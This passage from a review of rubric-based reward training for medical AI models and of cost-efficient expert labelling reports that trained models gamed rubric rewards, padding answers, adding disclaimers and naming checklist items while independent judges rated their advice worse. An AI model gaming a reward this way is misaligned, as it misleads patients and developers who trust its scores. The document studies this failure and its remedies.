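Training with the uncorrected drafts alone raised scores on HealthBench-Hard by 16.0 points, compared with 17.7 for the physicians' rubrics. The corrections mattered more on the full HealthBench, where the drafts gained 6.3 points and the physicians' rubrics gained 10.4, and in medical reasoning, where only the physicians' rubrics produced a gain. However, the drafts did better than the physicians' rubrics on safety and ethics.

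With the same questions, the principles matched or slightly exceeded the physicians' rubrics on the two HealthBench measures but trailed on the other five. The principles may have done better on HealthBench because they resemble it. They address urgency, uncertainty and the user's expertise, which closely match three of HealthBench's themes (emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and adapting to the user's expertise). The principles also came from rubrics that physicians had corrected, so their success shows that developers can reuse expert judgments, but not that developers can do without them.

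### Twenty-nine reusable criteria

Yang and colleagues took a similar approach in Health-SCORE, but started from HealthBench's own rubrics for tasks involving health data, such as interpreting laboratory results. They grouped criteria that expressed the same idea and, with expert review, reduced them to 29 reusable ones. For example, they merged two criteria about not inventing a patient's details or test results into one about staying faithful to the evidence. An AI model selects the relevant criteria for each question.

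Qwen3-8B scored 35% on held-out health-data conversations when it used only the relevant criteria, but 5% when it had to use all 29.

Models trained on the selected criteria did better on physician-written rubrics than models trained on generic criteria or on rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote for each question. On the held-out conversations, they were competitive with models trained on the physicians' original rubrics. The 29 criteria came from HealthBench, so the improvement on that benchmark is weaker evidence than it seems. The models also improved on a more independent test, CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of clinical safety and effectiveness with its own criteria.

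AI graders measured these gains in both projects. Physicians chose the criteria for HealthBench's grader, but the grader misses any fault those criteria don't cover.

### The same answers judged without the rubric

A rubric-based judge checks an answer against each criterion and adds up the results. A rubric-free judge reads two answers and decides which is better overall. In their May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as both kinds of judge. They compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's medical answers before and after training with the stronger of the two graders on AI-written rubrics from a collection called RubricHub.

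The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, out of 7.

| Quality | RubricHub, before | RubricHub, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
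| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The rubric-free judges were told to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it isn't neutral about length, and it made the reversal more likely.

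The reversal was much milder on HealthBench's prompts, where physicians had written the rubrics. Among the 718 prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the trained model scored higher under the rubric on 68%, while judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57%. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 31% over the same training, so a model can gain ten points on HealthBench while giving answers that other judges consider slightly worse.

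### How a sum of criteria rewards longer answers

Most of these projects calculate the reward like HealthBench's score, as a sum of criteria weighted by their points. Each criterion adds the same amount regardless of the rest of the answer, so an answer that omits the one urgent recommendation can make up the lost points with a reminder to drink water and a list of symptoms.

The criteria also mostly reward answers for what they include. Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model classify 12,956 rubric items and found that 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. In HealthBench, the shares were 76% and 23%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention far more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

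The gains from training matched the weights given to the rubric criteria. The trained model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and about as many of the other criteria as before. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. The average answer nearly tripled in length to about 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests this incentive without any training. Its researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale:

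- Adding correct material that nobody had asked for earned 22.7 points.
- Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it earned 7.3 points.
- Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test had almost no effect (+0.3).
- Deleting the most important recommendation cost only 0.9 points.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RubricHub's medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on criteria written for each conversation (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria include, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case, one of which was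 that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

The size of the fall depends on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, agrees with physicians slightly less than they agree with one another (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). With a judge from the same family as the training grader, the fall was 8 points instead of 28. With GPT-5.6-luna, it was from 33.7 to 14.4. There is good evidence of a fall, but its exact size is uncertain.

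### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The September study also trained models on rubrics for three other kinds of request. Two judges working without rubrics compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Requests | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
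|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in dialogue and writing. They disagreed almost completely about the science answers, which training had made more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra detail worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A verdict given without a rubric therefore depends heavily on how much weight the judge gives to completeness.

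The trained model's score on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, also fell in dialogue, by 7 points, compared with 29 in medicine and 11 in science. It rose by 16 points in writing.

Part of the explanation seems to be how much merely mentioning a checklist item raises the reward. In medicine, a mention raised it about a third as much as adding real content did. In dialogue, a mention raised it about an eighth as much, and in writing the effect was indistinguishable from zero. But science rubrics gave no reward for mere mentions, and the science answers still became less focused. The domains also differ in how many criteria a rubric contains and how specific they are, so four domains can't show whether the task or the rubric is responsible.

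Neither study tested the ClinAlign or Health-SCORE models, which may have declined less. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped training within 20 steps because scores had levelled off, whereas in the September study appropriateness fell from 56 to 36 in the first 50 steps. ClinAlign's models also improved on hard general requests, where an AI judge compares whole answers. This is some evidence against a general decline, but it doesn't cover medical advice.

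### Grouping criteria and naming the missing fault

The September study's main remedy changes how the criteria are combined. An AI model sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding what to do next. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. An answer that meets four of five criteria earns 80% of the points under a weighted sum but none under grouping, so meeting the fifth earns all the group's points. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points for a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care.

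| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
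| Rewritten groups plus an appropriateness criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Shortening the answers barely helped. Grouping and overall scoring each recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without reducing coverage, but every version in the table still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. That comparison favors the untrained model, though, because it gave short, cautious answers that missed most of the conversation-specific criteria.

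Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss of appropriateness to faults that the rubrics leave out, while the September study attributes it to the weighted sum. The table supports both explanations. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 9 points of appropriateness. Keeping the weighted sum but adding a criterion that the model stay in scope and suit the person asking recovered 8. Using that criterion with the rewritten groups recovered 17. The added criterion nearly matches what the physicians' criteria check, so part of its benefit comes from naming what is being measured.

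The same researchers avoided the loss by using rubric scores to select training answers. They fine-tuned the untrained model on a public set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about as high as with the rewritten groups. Some of the gain may have come from imitating better answers. The model's score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell from 65% to 60%. Supervised training doesn't always work either. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy HealthBench's rubrics, its scores rose on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on new ones.

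### Penalizing false claims and varying the rubric

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored a false statement on a criterion as −1 and an omission as 0, whereas yes-or-no grading gives both 0. Suppose one answer gets two of three criteria right and makes a false claim about the third, while another gets one right and omits the other two. Yes-or-no grading scores them 2/3 and 1/3, but the new method gives both 1/3. The false claim now lowers the score, although correct points can still offset it.

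The researchers also had three AI models write criteria independently and kept only those that all three supported. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 6.3 on HealthBench-Hard before training. Training with rubrics from any single AI model raised its score to between 23.6 and 26.0, and the shared criteria raised it to 32.7. Penalizing false claims brought it to 36.4. A final step, in which a judge compared answers whose rewards were all tied, brought it to 39.0. These figures come from one training run per method. The final model's score on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 87 to 75.

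The final score is slightly higher than the 37.7 scored by GPT-5 Mini, a much stronger model. But on MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam with an answer key, the trained model scored 17.0, less than half a point higher than before training, while GPT-5 Mini scored 45.1. A small model can evidently learn skills that raise its HealthBench-Hard score without acquiring much medical knowledge.

*Rubric Dropout* tries to prevent shortcuts by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then gets no credit on the steps where that criterion is missing. In medical training without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's HealthBench-Hard score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% late in training while the training grader's score kept rising. With about half of the criteria removed at each step, the late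 average was 30.1%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the late average was 26.2% with dropout, compared with 23.2% without it.

The method hardly changed the peak scores, so it mostly protects developers who train for too long. Removing similar criteria together helped further, because a near-duplicate left in place can keep rewarding the same shortcut.

### Few signs of blind review by physicians

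None of these six studies reports a blind comparison in which physicians judged a trained model's answers against the original model's. Zhu and colleagues came closest by having two medical experts rate criteria for 17 questions without knowing how the criteria were produced. The experts judged 99% of the full method's criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86% to 87% of those from a single AI model. They did not rate the trained model's answers.

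Cost doesn't seem to be the obstacle to having physicians compare the answers. At the rate Lyu and colleagues paid, three physicians could each spend ten minutes on each of 300 pairs of answers for $3,600, about a quarter of what ClinAlign spent on physicians' time. If the physicians also rated accuracy, completeness and length separately, their verdicts would show whether they agree with the judges that use a rubric or with those that don't.

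## How much expert labelling cheap labels can replace

Having physicians compare the medical answers would have cost a few thousand dollars, and less if cheap labels could do part of the work. How much they can do depends on how much of their error is shared and how much is random. For an average such as a win rate, the two combine as follows:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / number of labels

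Bias is the net effect of shared errors. Variance measures how much individual labels scatter, and it is about 0.25 per label when the win rate is near 50%.

### What bias costs

Suppose a win rate is 55% according to AI labels but would be 50% according to experts. Even with a million AI labels, the estimate would still be off by 5 points. With 100 unbiased expert labels, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is the square root of 0.25/100, which is also 5 points. So no number of these AI labels can estimate the win rate more accurately than about 100 expert labels.

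On a small budget the AI labels may still be the better purchase, because the same money buys so few expert ones. The two are equally accurate when

budget = 0.25 × (expert price − cheap price) / bias²

The table is based on an assumed cost of $5 per expert label, though ClinAlign's physicians cost about $2 per question. Cheap labels are more accurate than expert labels only below the break-even budget.

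| Bias of the cheap labels | Expert labels as accurate as unlimited cheap ones | Break-even budget, AI label at $0.01 | Break-even budget, crowd label at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,500 | $12,475 | $10,000 |
| 2 points | 625 | $3,119 | $2,500 |
| 5 points | 100 | $499 | $400 |
| 10 points | 25 | $125 | $100 |

Halving the bias of cheap labels quadruples the break-even budget, while cutting their price a hundredfold raises it by only a quarter. If an expert label cost $50, the break-even budget for AI labels with a 5-point bias would be about $5,000.

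A bias that is the same for every system leaves their ranking intact, but bias often varies between systems. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a case where a judge model completely reverses the ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, for a true score of 85, and model B gets the same 80 and 10 more right, for a true score of 90. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores 90 because it shares 10.

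Even a judge that agrees with experts on 85% of items can have a bias of up to 15 points in either direction. So without further assumptions, it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart.

### Correcting cheap labels with a shared sample

If experts label a random sample of the items, a developer can estimate the bias and remove it:

estimate = average cheap label on all items + average of (expert label − cheap label) on the shared sample

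Suppose AI labels give a model a 60% win rate over 10,000 comparisons. Experts judge 200 of those comparisons and give the model a 54% win rate, while the AI labels give it 61% on the same 200. The AI labels are 7 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 7 points from the original 60% gives a corrected win rate of 53%.

The correction also has random error, which shrinks as the two sources agree more often. Suppose each source prefers each model half the time. If they agree on 90% of comparisons, the difference between their labels is 0 on those and 1 or −1 on the rest, so its variance is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the expert labels alone. The 200 shared comparisons then give as precise an estimate as 500 expert labels. At 75% agreement the variance is 0.25, so the AI labels add nothing, and at 70% they make the estimate less precise.

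Scaling the cheap labels by a suitable weight prevents that loss. When cheap labels are plentiful, the variance becomes

variance = (1 − ρ²) × variance with expert labels alone

where ρ is the correlation between the expert and cheap labels. In this balanced case, ρ equals Cohen's kappa. The table shows how many expert labels each version needs, as a share of the number needed without any cheap labels.

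| Agreement | Correlation | Plain correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 120% | 84% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 40% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 20% | 19% |

The savings are smaller when one model wins most of the time. In Chatbot Arena's battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, users agreed with one of the experts on 73% of comparisons, but this was no more often than chance would predict, so their votes would have saved almost none of that expert's work. Dorner and colleagues prove that cheap labels can be useless in this way at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, even if they are unbiased. The developer can't know that the bias is zero without paying experts to check.

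### Why savings rarely exceed half

Dorner and colleagues also found a limit that applies to the newest models. They assume that a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. Then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the weighted correction reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many cheap labels the developer adds. They proved that no unbiased method can do better with the same yes-or-no labels unless it uses information about the individual items.

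This is because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to find. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 10 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. ρ² is then 0.44, which saves 44% of the expert labels. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, the saving is only 20%.

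Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest share of expert labels that AI judges could replace on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons with expert votes. When the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, this share stayed below half except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Replacing the verdicts with the probability that a judge assigned to each answer raised the share somewhat.

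The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could in principle cut the number of expert labels needed to a quarter. A judge might gain that advantage by seeing a reference answer hidden from the model or by running the code. The proof doesn't assume the judge is an AI model, so the limit also applies to crowd workers.

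The theorem's assumption fits accuracy scores better than win rates. In a close comparison, the evaluated model's win rate is near 50%, and any useful judge agrees with experts more often than that. The theorem then sets no limit on the share of expert labels a judge can replace, but replacing half would still take about 85% agreement. ClinAlign's physicians agreed with one another on about 70% of pairs. A judge that agreed with a physician at that rate would replace only 16% of the labels in an evenly matched comparison.

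### How many items experts should see

Cheap labels also cost money, and the correction needs many of them. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share of items to send to experts when the choice is random:

share = √[(cheap price / expert price) × D / (V − D)]

Cheap labels are worth buying only if D, their average squared difference from expert labels, is less than V × expert price / (expert price + cheap price), where V is the variance of the expert labels.

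With 90% agreement in a balanced comparison, V is 0.25 and D is 0.10. If AI labels cost $0.01 each and expert labels cost $5, experts should label 3.7% of the items, and the evaluation costs 45% as much as an equally accurate one by experts alone. With crowd labels at $1 each instead, experts should label 37% of the items, and the evaluation costs 96% as much as the expert-only one.

Expert time is more useful when experts review more of the items that the cheap rater is likely to get wrong. But every item, even one on which a crowd is unanimous, must have some chance of expert review, and the correction must give more weight to items that were less likely to be chosen.

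Angelopoulos and colleagues used this approach to estimate GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the method needed about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive rater was an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts, so the result is weak evidence of how much specialist labelling a developer could save. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the method also did better than human labels alone, but choosing uncertain items did little better than choosing at random.

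### Savings at Meta and in translation

Meta has used a combination of expert and crowd labels on its own products. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes Maven, a statistical model for yes-or-no tasks. Maven combines both kinds of label with the ranking of the evaluated model's scores, and it can fill in missing expert labels. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, Maven reduced labelling costs by 42% for one production model, and its estimate was indistinguishable from the experts' and had the same variance. The published abstract omits the 42% figure, and a result from one model can't show how typical the saving is.

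Reported gains can be larger for methods that assume more about the data. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* fits one statistical model to the scores of several classifiers, and reports 5.1 times less error than with labelled data alone. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply, because the method uses several classifiers' scores and doesn't have to be unbiased. But its assumptions may fail, for instance if the classifiers make the same mistakes.

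Savings in translation are much smaller. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the weighted correction to six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They estimated how far apart two systems' average human scores were, so the saving depends on this correlation:

share of human labels saved ≈ correlation(human score difference, metric score difference)²

Both differences compare two systems' translations of the same segment. Gao and colleagues averaged the savings over all pairs of systems.

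| Dataset | Best metric | Labels saved by the best metric | Labels saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

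Even metrics that rank whole translation systems well save few human labels. For Czech to Ukrainian translation, the systems' average scores on the metric BLEURT correlated with their average human scores at 0.98, yet using BLEURT saved only 11% of the labels. Averaging over many segments hides a metric's errors on individual ones, but the number of labels saved depends on how well the metric predicts differences on individual segments.

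Noise in the human scores also limits how many labels a metric can replace. If annotators' inconsistency accounts for half of the variance in score differences, even a metric that captured all the real differences would replace only half of the labels.

Having people score both systems on the same texts probably helps more than any metric. Gao and colleagues calculated that using different texts for each system would raise the variance of the human-only comparison by 16% to 181% on average. By that measure, using the same texts saves roughly 14% to 64% of the labels, which is more than the best metric saves in five of the six datasets.

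The correction still helps avoid false confidence. With the judge-based metric GEMBA, 95% confidence intervals based on the metric alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

### Why training is harder to correct

An evaluation produces one score for a fixed set of answers, so a developer can correct it by estimating the cheap rater's average bias and subtracting it. Subtracting the same amount from every score has no effect on training, which depends only on the differences between answers' scores. A correction for training therefore has to identify which answers the cheap rater overvalues.

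Answers that the judge overrates also become more common as training rewards them. Suppose a judge scores padded answers 20 points too high and other answers correctly. If a quarter of the model's answers are padded, the average score is 5 points too high. If training raises the padded share to three-quarters, the average score is 15 points too high, and subtracting the 5 points measured at the start still leaves an error of 10 points.

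Adding a few expert labels to the training data does little to correct the bias in AI labels. If 1,000 of 100,000 labels come from experts and the AI labels have a 5-point bias, the mixture still has a bias of 4.95 points. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) warns that simple mixing generally fails to correct the bias and may even reinforce it.

Some newer methods apply the two-source correction to the training updates. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators and reports results competitive with fully human-labelled training, using substantially fewer human labels. The improvement over training on uncorrected AI labels was largest when those labels agreed least with human preferences.

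Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out that removing all of the bias can make the updates too noisy when human labels are scarce. They apply only part of the correction:

share applied = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the bias of the AI-based update, S is the part of the human labels' variance that the AI labels can't predict, and n is the number of human-labelled examples. A developer might estimate a win rate from 100 expert labels and unlimited AI labels that put it 5 points off. If the AI labels predict nothing about individual expert labels, B² and S/n are both 0.0025. Applying half of the correction is then best, and it reduces the typical error from 5 points to 3.5. But the developer has to estimate B, and a small human sample makes that estimate noisy too.

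Frankel and colleagues re-estimate these quantities on every batch during reinforcement learning, because the model's answers keep changing. A trusted source must therefore score some new answers throughout training, which would be slow and expensive if specialists did the scoring. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, Frankel and colleagues report better results than with earlier correction methods.

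RLTHF matched fully human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. This much larger saving came from correcting labels on a fixed dataset, which is easier than correcting rewards for answers that change during training.

### Weighting noisy preference data

Expert labels can also help developers decide which cheap labels to use. Driss and colleagues give each training example a weight, train a reward model, and measure its loss on a small, trusted target set. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected that loss, adjust the weights, and repeat. This gives more weight to examples that help on the target set and less to spam or misleading votes.

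For science, mathematics and programming, the target set contained 6,796 comparisons labelled by qualified people or checked against known answers. The training data were about 156,000 votes by Arena users. Weighting the votes lowered the loss on separate test comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557, where guessing would score 0.693. The reward model had learned very little about these subjects from the unweighted votes, since it typically gave the preferred answer a 51.5% probability, compared with 50% for guessing. Weighting raised this to 57.3%.

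On "Expert" prompts, weighting also reduced the loss at every training set size tested, though users had supplied the target labels. Weighting can't remove a mistake that the target set shares with the training data.

The method also made AI labels a useful supplement to human votes. Without weights, adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human votes gave worse results than the human votes alone. With weights, the combination did better than either source alone. All these gains are in a reward model's predictions. Driss and colleagues didn't train a language model on the rewards to see whether its answers improved.

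They tested how best to use a limited supply of trusted labels. At every budget they tried, test loss was lowest when they used 250 of the science, mathematics and programming comparisons to set the weights and trained on the rest.
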